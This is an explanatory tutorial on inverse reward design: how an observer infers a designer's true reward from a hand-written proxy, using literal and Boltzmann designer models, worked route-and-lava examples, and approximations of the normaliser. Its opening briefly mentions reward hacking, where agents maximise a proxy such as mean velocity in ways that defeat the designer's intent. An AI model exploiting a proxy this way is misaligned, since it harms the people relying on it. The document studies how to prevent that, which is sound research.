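# Models of how designers choose proxy rewards

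## Why inferring a designer's intent requires a model of the designer

A designer model is an assumption about how a person chooses the reward function for an artificial agent. A reward function is a rule that scores what the agent does, and the agent acts to get the highest score it can. Engineers often write these rules by hand, and the rules rarely cover everything the engineers care about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a driving task whose designer wants traffic to flow and rewards mean velocity. Vehicles that maximise mean velocity may block the highway on-ramps.

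The proxy reward is the function the designer writes down. The true reward is the function that ranks behaviours as she would. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes the designer as knowing the true reward only implicitly and having to turn an intuition into numbers.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) named the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy alone. It proposed treating the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Using a proxy as evidence requires a model of how designers with different true rewards choose proxies, just as using a thermometer reading as evidence about temperature requires knowing how thermometers respond to heat.

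### Agents, environments and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment over time. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy.

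Removing the reward from this description leaves what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a world model. It describes everything that can happen but not which outcomes are good. Somebody has to add the reward, and the theory of Markov decision processes does not cover where it comes from.

Designers commonly build rewards from features, which are measurable quantities of a trajectory such as its length. Write φ(ξ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ, and w for a list of weights. The reward is then the weighted sum

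$$r(\xi; w) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still lists this form as a common simplification that keeps reward inference tractable and easy to explain. But it restricts the candidate rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inference cannot do well unless some candidate comes close to the true reward. For example, if a robot stored terrain types as raw red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of the three would rank the terrains properly.

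Inverse reward design also assumes that a true reward exists. Reinforcement learning rests on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this claim precise for a designer who is separate from the agent. A reward function expresses her preferences if she prefers one policy to another exactly when the first policy's expected total reward stays higher from some time onward. If no reward function expresses the designer's preferences, inverse reward design has no true reward to recover.

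### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, were the first in this line of work to treat the choice of a reward function as a problem in its own right. Their setting was evolutionary. They took an agent, a distribution of environments, a space of possible reward functions, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history, and they searched for the reward function that yields the highest expected fitness. (For agents that learn imperfectly, it need not resemble the fitness function.)

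Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put a fallible person in the place of evolution. Their reward design problem has four parts:

$$P = \langle r^*, \tilde M, \tilde{\mathcal R}, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\rangle$$

Here r* is the true reward, M̃ is the environment the designer has in mind, and R̃ is her menu of candidate proxies. Her robot model, π, is her belief about which trajectories the agent will follow in M̃ when given a proxy r̃. Her task is to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores highest on r*. Because she judges a proxy by what it makes the agent do, a function that looks nothing like her true reward can still be an excellent choice.

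The framework is still used, sometimes with a substitute for the true reward. In *RDA* (2026), the designer supplies an instruction, such as a text or a video, and a score function measures how well the agent's behaviour matches it. The menu, environment and learning procedure have the same roles as before.

In the inverse problem, an observer knows the environment, the menu, the robot model and the proxy that the designer wrote, and wants to infer the true reward, r*. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that the candidate true rewards need not be the same as the rewards on the menu. A designer may care about things that no function on her menu can express.

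Inverse reward design is related to an older method, inverse reinforcement learning. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described planning as a procedure that takes in a reward function and returns a trajectory, and inverse reinforcement learning as the opposite, taking in observed behaviour and returning a reward function. Inverse reward design takes in a proxy reward function and returns beliefs about the intended one. People overlook the need for an inference, probably because a proxy is already a reward function, which makes it easier to mistake for a statement of someone's goals than a video of them driving.

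Bayes' rule carries out the inversion. Before seeing the proxy, the observer gives each candidate true reward r a prior probability P(r). After seeing it, the probabilities become

$$P(r \mid \tilde r) = \frac{P(\tilde r \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\tilde r \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, and the denominator normalizes it. The designer model is the factor P(r̃ | r), the probability that a designer with true reward r writes the proxy r̃. Neither the world model nor the proxy contains this probability, so the observer has to supply it separately.

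Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same rule to many kinds of human feedback, from comparing two trajectories to pressing an off switch. In each case a person picks from a set of options, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour. When the feedback is a proxy reward, the options are the menu of proxies the designer could have chosen. They caution that the set of options is often unobserved, and that guessing it wrong can make the inference worse.

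### The route example

This example, adapted from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, illustrates the designer model. An engineer builds a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards speed and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

A route's three features are its steps, grass cells and lava cells. The three candidate true rewards each have prior probability 1/3, and the menu consists of the same three functions.

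| Reward | Weight per step | Weight per grass cell | Weight per lava cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (speed only) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| G (speed, avoid grass) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| GL (speed, avoid grass and lava) | −1 | −2 | −10 |

The designer has only one environment in mind, the training world. It offers a grass route of 4 steps, 3 of them on grass, and a dirt route of 6 steps. The robot later enters a second world, which offers a lava route of 3 steps, 1 of them on lava, and a detour of 5 steps that touches neither grass nor lava. The designer knows that the robot plans perfectly, so it takes the route with the highest value under whatever reward it has.

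| World | Route | Value under S | Value under G | Value under GL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Grass route | −4 | −10 | −10 |
| Training | Dirt route | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Second | Lava route | −3 | −3 | −13 |
| Second | Detour | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The designer writes G, under which the grass route, for instance, is worth 4 × (−1) + 3 × (−2) = −10. In the training world, the robot takes the dirt route. In the second world, if it simply follows G, it takes the lava route, since −3 is higher than −5.

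Whether that is a mistake depends on her true reward, which the proxy does not determine. If her true reward is S or G, the lava route is the best one available, and a detour would waste 2 units. If her true reward is GL, the lava route gives her −13, while the best available route would give her −5. Her regret, the true reward lost compared with the best available behaviour, is then 8.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified in an environment when a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy would. Whether a proxy is misspecified therefore depends on both the true reward and the environment. If the true reward is GL, G is misspecified in the second world but not in the training world. If the true reward is S, G is misspecified only in the training world, where the designer would have preferred the grass route and optimizing G earns her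 2 units less than the best policy would.

Mindermann and colleagues describe the same gap in a shopping assistant that buys airline tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight leg. She first penalises price alone, and the assistant picks a 6-dollar flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the assistant picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. She never penalises overnight legs, because the flights in front of her gave her no reason to, and the assistant later buys a cheaper overnight flight. Her proxy puts no weight on overnight legs, so a shopper who did not mind them could have written the same function.

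How likely is it, then, that the designer who wrote G wants lava avoided?

### The literal designer

The ordinary practice is to skip the question and let the robot optimise the proxy as written. Ratner and colleagues observe that this practice contains an implicit assumption, namely that the chosen reward matches the designer's true one. Written as a designer model, the assumption is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = 1 \text{ if } \tilde r = r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

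This is the literal designer. If she wants S she always writes S, if she wants G she always writes G, and if she wants GL she always writes GL. In the route example, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she wants lava avoided as

$$P(GL \mid G) = \frac{0 \times \tfrac13}{0 \times \tfrac13 + 1 \times \tfrac13 + 0 \times \tfrac13} = 0.$$

Treating the proxy as the true reward therefore also requires assumptions about the designer. It assumes that her true reward is among the options she can choose from, that she finds it, and that she never makes a mistake. Under these assumptions, she has zero probability of choosing a proxy she didn't intend, and if her proxy gives lava no weight, she must have considered lava and been indifferent to it.

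Giving GL zero probability does more damage than giving it a small probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot cautious by sampling reward functions from the posterior and choosing the trajectory with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Under the literal model, GL never appears in the sample, so the robot drives across the lava however cautiously it plans. Later evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability, which stays at zero.

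The literal model also fits badly with what designers do. Ratner and colleagues asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments belonging to one task. Suppose the designer writes G for the training world and the simpler S for a second world, because it has no grass. Under the literal model, she writes only her true reward, so writing G rules out S, writing S rules out G, and either one rules out GL. No candidate is left, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Revision causes the same problem, because Alice's price-only reward and her later reward with a penalty for stops cannot both be her true reward.

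Counting only the final version would restore consistency, but it means accepting that the earlier versions were wrong, and it requires a reason to believe that the last revision removed the last error. The designer's own check doesn't provide that reason, because the robot takes the dirt route in the training world under both G and GL. A designer who forgot lava therefore sees the same satisfactory result as one who doesn't care about it.

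The literal reading needs no menu, no robot model and no record of which environments the designer had in mind. It also avoids pointless detours by the robot when the proxy is right. It is a reasonable working assumption when the agent will meet only situations the designer has checked.

### How far the answer depends on the assumption

Replacing the zero shows how much the inference depends on the designer model. In the route example, the model reduces to the probabilities that the designer writes G if she wants S, if she wants G, and if she wants GL. With equal priors, the probability that she wants lava avoided is the third probability divided by the sum of all three.

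A forgetful designer writes her true reward correctly, except that when she wants GL, she leaves out lava with probability f and so writes G. The three numbers are then 0, 1 and f, and the posterior probability of GL is f / (1 + f).

Let q be this probability. If the robot maximises expected true reward, the lava route is worth −3 − 10q and the detour −5, so the detour is better once q exceeds 0.2. For the forgetful designer, q reaches 0.2 when f = 0.25. Ratner and colleagues note that planning for expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which here gives lava a weight of −10q.

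| Designer model | Writes G if she wants S | Writes G if she wants G | Writes G if she wants GL | Posterior of GL | Better route in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | Lava route |
| Forgets lava 1 time in 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | Lava route |
| Forgets lava 9 times in 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 47% | Detour |
| Picks from the menu at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33% | Detour |

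In all four rows, the evidence is that the designer wrote G. Only the assumption about her changes, and the robot's route changes with it. If she picks at random, the posterior equals the prior because her proxy carries no information. If she is forgetful, the probability of GL never exceeds one half, even if she forgets lava every time, because a designer who wants G would also have written G.

Other choices of the three numbers can produce any posterior, including certainty that she wants lava avoided. Suppose a designer writes G whenever she wants GL, GL whenever she wants S, and S whenever she wants G. If she writes G, she must want GL. Nobody believes in such a designer, but we rule her out because of our beliefs about people, since the proxy itself is compatible with her.

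Some questions about proxies can be answered without a specific model of the designer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat the proxy as random given the true reward and leave its distribution largely open. Their main condition is that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy does not depend on the environment in which the agent acts. They measure how many bits of information the proxy and true reward carry about each other (their mutual information), and prove results about when optimising a proxy ends in disaster, for both hand-written and learned rewards. But an observer cannot infer from the number of bits alone which true reward a given proxy favours. In the route example, the literal designer and the scrambled designer both transmit log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, but they lead to opposite conclusions about lava.

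Inferring a posterior from a proxy therefore requires an account of how people choose. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) describe the account behind inverse reward design as "bounded specification", in which the designer is competent but limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the more true reward a proxy's behaviour earns in the training environment, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. For a designer who wants lava avoided, G is as good a choice as GL, because both send the robot along the dirt route, which has a true reward of −6. G is a poor choice for a designer who wants only speed, because it leads to a true reward of −6 when S would have led to −4. The usual formula for turning this assumption into probabilities is exponential.

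## The Boltzmann designer

A Boltzmann designer tends to write proxies that make the robot behave well by her own standards, and she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put this into a formula. If her true reward is r and she has the environment M̃ in mind, her chance of writing the proxy r̃ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi)\mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\right)}{Z(r)}$$

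The expectation in the numerator is the proxy's score, which is the average true reward of the trajectories the designer expects from a robot that optimises r̃ in M̃.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the score matters. At β = 0 she picks from the menu at random, and as β grows the best proxies take all the probability. The normaliser Z(r) adds up the same exponential for every proxy on the menu, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

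$$Z(r)=\sum_{\tilde r' \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi)\mid \tilde r', \tilde M\,]\right)$$

For a fixed true reward, the ratio of two proxies' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their scores). At β = 1, a proxy that earns 1 unit more true reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that earns 4 units more is about 55 times as likely.

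Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

$$P(r \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi)\mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\right)}{Z(r)}\,P(r)$$

Z(r) sums over the proxies the designer might have written, and its value depends on the true reward. It is easy to confuse with the denominator of Bayes' rule, which sums over the true rewards she might have. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confused the two.

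### The route example at three values of β

In the training world, the robot takes the grass route under the proxy S and the dirt route under both G and GL. At β = 1, the scores and probabilities are as follows.

| She wants | Score of S | Score of G and of GL | Chance she writes S | Chance she writes G | Chance she writes GL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −4 | −6 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| G | −10 | −6 | 0.009 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
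| GL | −10 | −6 | 0.009 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

For example, a designer who wants S writes G with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶) = 0.107. The designer wrote G, so the posterior comes from the column for G. With equal priors, the probability that she wants S is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.495 + 0.495), or about 0.10, and the probabilities for G and GL are about 0.45 each.

| β | Chance of writing G if she wants S, G, GL | Posterior of S | Posterior of G | Posterior of GL |
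|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.107, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Infinite | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probability that she wants lava avoided stays between 1/3 and 1/2 whatever β is. That is above the threshold of 0.2, so a robot that maximises expected true reward always takes the detour. Even a perfect Boltzmann designer differs from the literal designer. She never chooses a proxy that leads to worse behaviour in the training world, but she picks at random between proxies that lead to the same behaviour, so her choice of G does not rule out GL.

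All the information in this inference comes from the normaliser. The dirt route is worth −6 under all three true rewards, so the numerator for G is e⁻⁶ in every row, and without Z(r) the posterior would equal the prior. S loses probability because a designer who wants S could have had −4, which makes Z(S) larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this calibration, and they prove that adding a constant to a feature across all trajectories leaves the posterior unchanged. For example, a fixed toll of 100 on both routes would multiply the numerator and the normaliser by the same factor.

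The example assumes that the designer expects a perfect planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume she expects a slightly erratic robot, whose chance of following a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's proxy reward. With that robot model, the posterior of S at β = 1 would be 0.12.

### Where the exponential comes from

Many formulas would assign higher probabilities to better proxies. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula from one assumption about the person and one about the observer.

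Jeon and colleagues assume that the person does not always find the best option. Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and information, proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they accept a good enough option. Jeon and colleagues represent this as an average shortfall, ε, so over many choices the person's true reward averages ε less than the best available.

They also suppose that the observer knows ε and nothing else about how she errs. Many probability distributions over the menu have the required average score. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed, the observer picks the most spread-out of them, because any other choice would add information he doesn't have. If R is a proxy's score and P is its probability, he maximises the entropy −Σ P log P while holding Σ P·R at its required value. Setting the derivative to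 zero gives log P = βR + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula.

Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one β. As ε approaches 0, β goes to infinity. If ε equals the shortfall from picking at random, β is 0. If ε is larger than that, β is negative and the designer favours bad behaviour. In the route example, a designer who wants S and has β = 1 loses 2 units about 21% of the time, so ε is about 0.43.

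The derivation is valid, but it doesn't fully justify the formula. Simon's satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, and Jeon and colleagues describe a different designer by replacing the threshold with an average. A satisficer who wants S and accepts any behaviour worth at least −6 is equally happy with all three proxies, so she writes each with probability 1/3. If she raises the threshold to −5, she always writes S, which no Boltzmann designer with a finite β does.

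Inverse reward design also uses the same β for every candidate true reward, whereas the derivation fixes β separately for each. At β = 1, a designer who wants G has an average shortfall of only 0.04, because her one possible mistake loses 4 units and she almost never makes it. If her average shortfall were 0.43, like that of the designer who wants S, her β would be 0.36. Here that change only moves the posterior of S from 0.10 to 0.11. But "equally rational" can mean having the same β or the same average shortfall, and the maximum-entropy argument does not determine which.

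The maximum-entropy argument also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the designer beyond ε. If the observer knows that engineers often forget rare terrain or copy weights from an earlier project, the same principle would give a different distribution.

### Proxies as one kind of noisy choice

The other argument for the exponential, made by Jeon and colleagues, is that researchers in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence already use it widely to model people's choices. They call any feedback that fits this model a reward-rational choice. A grounding function, ψ, maps each of the person's options to robot behaviour.

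| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a proxy | The menu of proxies | What the robot does in the training environment under that proxy |
| Gives a demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |

The practical benefit is that an observer can combine them. If the choices c₁ to cₙ are independent once the true reward is fixed, and each option stands for one trajectory, their joint probability is a product:

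$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\right)}$$

Suppose the engineer who wrote G then sees the two routes of the second world and says she prefers the detour. With β = 1 for this answer too, she would choose the detour with probability 0.12 if she wanted S or G, because it is 2 units worse under either reward, and with probability above 0.999 if she wanted GL. Updating on her answer raises the posterior probability of GL from 0.45 to 0.87.

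Jeon and colleagues give a larger example in which a robot arm has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They considered 1,371 candidate weightings and took β to be infinite, so each choice rules out any weighting under which another option would have earned more true reward. A proxy that worked in two training environments left many weightings possible, and some of these brought the arm too close to the person in two other environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only weightings that produced the right behaviour in all four environments.

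Proxies fit into the same mathematics as comparisons, but that doesn't show that people's errors in writing proxies follow the same Boltzmann curve. Someone comparing two trajectories can see both, whereas a designer has to predict what a robot will do with her proxy reward, or run it and see, and nobody has listed the possible rewards for her. Evidence that people compare trajectories in a Boltzmann-like way is therefore only weak evidence about how they design rewards.

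### Are costly errors rarer, and are errors independent?

Under the formula, errors that lose more reward are less likely. Suppose an engineer wants G and means to type −2 for grass. If she types −1 instead, the grass route earns −7 under the mistyped reward, so the robot still takes the dirt route and she loses nothing. If she leaves out the minus sign and types +2, the robot takes the grass route and she loses 4 units of reward. At β = 1, the second error should be about 55 times rarer than the first.

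Typing alone doesn't make harmful slips rarer than harmless ones, but testing could. If the designer runs the robot before releasing the proxy, she will probably notice it driving across the lawn, whereas she has no reason to notice a harmless slip. The premise that harmful errors are rarer is therefore plausible when she watches the behaviour her proxy produces and the errors show up in the environments she watches. It is hard to defend if she writes down weights and never runs the robot.

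The weaker premise is that errors are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and implicitly assumes, for example, independent and identically distributed errors. They left systematic errors and studies of human designers to future work.

Assuming that errors are independent across proxies has little effect with one proxy but matters a great deal with several. Suppose the engineer writes S for the training world and S again for another world with the same two route values. At β = 1, each S is 87 times as likely if she wants S as if she wants G. If the errors are independent, the two proxies together favour S by about 7,500 to 1. But if she wants G and wrote S because she misread how the simulator counts grass cells, she will misread it the same way next time. The second proxy then adds almost no evidence, so the right ratio is still about 87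 to 1, and an observer who assumes independence will be far too confident that she wants S.

Designers also learn, but a constant β makes a designer's tenth proxy as error-prone as her first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which infers rewards from an agent that is still improving, uses Boltzmann rationality to represent the agent's inability to optimise the true reward, not its learning or exploration. It models learning with a separate assumption that the agent's estimate of the reward converges to the truth. A model of a designer whose proxies improve would need a similar assumption.

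### Computing the normaliser

The normaliser was easy to compute for a menu of three proxies, but it is the main obstacle for a realistic menu. To score each proxy, the observer has to solve a planning problem to work out what the robot would do with that proxy in the training environment. With three features and ten possible values for each weight, the menu has 1,000 proxies, so the observer needs 1,000 planning runs. With 50 features, the number that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in their harder experiments, even two values per weight give about 10¹⁵ proxies.

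Statisticians call such a likelihood "doubly intractable". The sum over true rewards in Bayes' rule is often intractable too, but it is the same for every candidate true reward, so it cancels when standard sampling methods compare two candidates. Z(r) depends on the candidate, so it does not cancel.

One way around this is to sample. The observer draws N proxies with weights w₁ to w_N, plans once for each, and stores the resulting feature totals φ₁ to φ_N. He can reuse these for every candidate true reward, because the behaviour a proxy produces does not depend on what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add a term for the candidate w itself, which gives

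$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i\right)$$

where φ_w holds the feature totals of the behaviour that is best for w. Copies of the paper disagree about the first term. One version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prints it as wᵀφ_w, with neither the exponential nor β, while another rendering of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the full exponential shown here. The shorter form must be a misprint. For the reward S in the training world it would add −4 to a sum of small positive numbers, which would make the normaliser, and with it the probability, negative.

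The extra term matters because a small sample may miss the behaviour that scores highest under a candidate true reward. Suppose the sample contains only G and GL. Without the extra term, the calculation leaves out the grass route, which a designer who wants S could have had, and all three true rewards come out equally probable. Including the term lowers the posterior of S to 0.14, which is still above the exact 0.10 because the term counts the dirt route a third time for G and GL.

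The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

$$\hat P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\left(\sum_{\xi} \exp\left(w^\top \phi(\xi)\right)\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here φ̃ denotes the feature totals the proxy leads to in the training environment. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for learning from demonstrations, would use the same formula for β demonstrations with those totals. The observer optimises the proxy in the training environment, pretends that the designer demonstrated the result β times, and infers her reward from that. The better he thinks she is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations he pretends to have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this unsurprising, since they see a proxy as merely a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

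In the route example at β = 1, the proxy G becomes a single demonstration of the dirt route. A noisy demonstrator would take that route with probability 0.12 if she wanted S and 0.98 if she wanted G or GL. The posterior is then 0.06 for S and 0.47 each for G and GL, which is close to the exact answer. The two differ partly because two proxies on the menu lead to the dirt route, but the new sum counts that route only once.

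The approximation gets worse for very reliable designers. Suppose the candidate true rewards include one like G but with a weight of −5 per grass cell. In the exact model with a large β, G and this stricter reward explain the proxy equally well, because the dirt route is best under both. But 100 pretend demonstrations, all on the dirt route, are about six times as likely under the stricter reward, since a noisy demonstrator who wanted G would probably have crossed the grass at least once. The designer never gave those demonstrations, so the evidence that she cares more about avoiding grass is spurious.

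Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used both approximations in their experiments with a lava-filled grid world.

### What happens when β is wrong

The choice of β did not affect the robot's route when the engineer wrote G, but it does if her proxy may have been a mistake even in the training world. Suppose she writes S, and the robot then enters the second world.

| Assumed β | Posterior of S | Posterior of GL | Route the robot takes | Regret if she wants S | Regret if she wants GL |
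|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | Detour | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Lava route | 0 | 8 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | Lava route | 0 | 8 |

The switch happens at a β of about 0.25. An observer who assumes a β higher than the designer's true value mistakes her errors for her preferences. If he assumes a lower β, he gives too little weight to proxies that were correct, and at β = 0 he ignores her choice of proxy entirely.

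Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured these losses for demonstrations, comparisons and "e-stops", in which a person picks the point at which a robot should halt, but not for proxy rewards. Their simulated people navigated a 10-by-10 grid whose cells had four colours, and the unknown reward gave each colour a weight. One version of the inference assumed β = 1. Another fitted β from calibration data, in which the person pursued four known reward functions and gave five responses for each. A third used the true β. Each version then learned the unknown reward from five responses and was scored by normalised regret, where 0 matches the best policy and 1 matches random behaviour.

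When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the version with a fitted β did about as well as the version given the true β. The version with the default β of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that value implies. When they were more reliable, its regret was hardly worse, although its estimates of the weights were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when no good estimate of β is available.

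They back this advice with three short proofs, one of which has a gap. That proof is meant to show that if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes. It compares the exponentiated reward of her choice across candidates but omits the normaliser, and the claim can fail once the normaliser is included. For example, suppose an optimal designer wants S and writes S, and add a candidate reward that subtracts 2 per step instead of 1. At β = 1, the proxy S has probability 0.96 under the new candidate and 0.79 under S, so the new candidate fits better. The mistake is harmless here because the two rewards rank all routes the same way. The other half of their argument holds. If a person's choice earns c less true reward than the best choice, the likelihood of her true reward is at most exp(−βc), so it shrinks exponentially as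 the assumed β rises.

Real people also make errors that no value of β describes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic about chance events. Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. When a simulated person was both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. A lower β can thus partly account for some systematic error by treating it as noise.

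This stops working when the person is optimistic. The best-fitting β varied a great deal with the reward the person was pursuing, so a value calibrated on one reward did not suit another. Under extreme optimism, no combination of candidate reward and β described the behaviour well. The method also failed under severe short-sightedness, but there it failed because many candidate rewards described the behaviour about as well as the true one.

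A study with human participants gave similar results. Each participant provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant pressed nothing. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but did not detectably improve inference from comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot also chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These figures come from 35 trials with only seven people.

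In the simulations, a demonstration gave the robot more information than a comparison when people were reliable, but less when they were unreliable. A demonstrator chooses among a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little, whereas someone comparing a well-chosen pair has to give an informative answer. A designer writing a proxy also chooses from a large set, so an error-prone designer may reveal more by answering a few comparisons than by writing a reward function.

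### Estimating β

Recent work supports the advice to guess low, at least when data are scarce. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and ran the inference on each with all four values of β. With few demonstrations, the inference worked best when it assumed a demonstrator less rational than the real one. A designer usually supplies only one proxy, so the result may also apply to reward design.

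Other researchers estimate β instead of guessing it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person by maximum likelihood from pairwise comparisons. The paper's error bound shows that a 10% error in the estimate of β alone shifts the inferred differences in utility by about 10%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with how reliable each answer is likely to be, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. Setting β by hand remains common. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, simulates people's preferences with β fixed at 5.

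The effect of a given β depends on the units of the reward, because only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. If the route example counted each step as −2 and scaled the other weights to match, a designer with β = 1 who wants S would write G with probability 0.02 instead of 0.107. An observer who sees only choices therefore cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

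Ghosal and colleagues separate them by giving people a known reward to pursue, though they concede that this assumes people can be made to adopt a given reward function. The method is harder to use with reward designers, because a participant who receives the true reward as a list of weights can copy it out as her proxy, and the experiment would then measure only copying. An experimenter would have to convey the goal some other way, perhaps through examples of good and bad behaviour, and then see which reward functions people write. None of these studies did that. Their estimates of β describe people who demonstrate, compare or press a stop button, so the right value for people who write rewards is still a guess.

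## The designer who checks only the situations she anticipates

The Boltzmann formula scores a proxy by the behaviour it produces in an environment, M̃. The route example assumed that M̃ was the training world. When modelling a real designer, the observer has to decide which environments to include in M̃, and this choice can matter more than β. Raising β from zero to infinity only moved the probability that the engineer wants lava avoided from 0.33 to 0.50, while adding one more world to M̃ moves it from 0.45 to 0.0003.

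The anticipated situations are the environments that the designer has in mind or tests when she chooses a proxy. Papers usually call them training environments. The standard assumption about them combines four premises:

- She has particular environments in mind.
- She judges a proxy by what the robot does in those environments.
- She gives no weight to any other environment.
- The robot knows which environments she had in mind.

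Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the first three premises into one assumption and supply the fourth by giving the robot the training environment as an input. A designer can satisfy some of these premises and violate others.

### Behaviourally equivalent proxies

Two proxies are behaviourally equivalent if they make the robot act the same way in all the anticipated situations. Since the designer scores a proxy only by that behaviour, equivalent proxies get the same score whatever she wants, and she is equally likely to write either:

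$$\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r_1, \tilde M) = \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r_2, \tilde M) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\tilde r_1 \mid r, \tilde M) = P(\tilde r_2 \mid r, \tilde M) \text{ for every } r$$

The observer therefore reaches the same posterior whether the engineer writes G or GL. The two are equivalent in the training world, so if she anticipated only that world, her silence about lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

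If the engineer had written GL, with its explicit −10 for lava, the same argument would still give a posterior of 0.10 for S and 0.45 each for G and GL. An observer who accepts all four premises therefore has to ignore the penalty she wrote. Most people would infer from the penalty that she had thought of lava, but an observer can infer this only if unsure which situations she anticipated.

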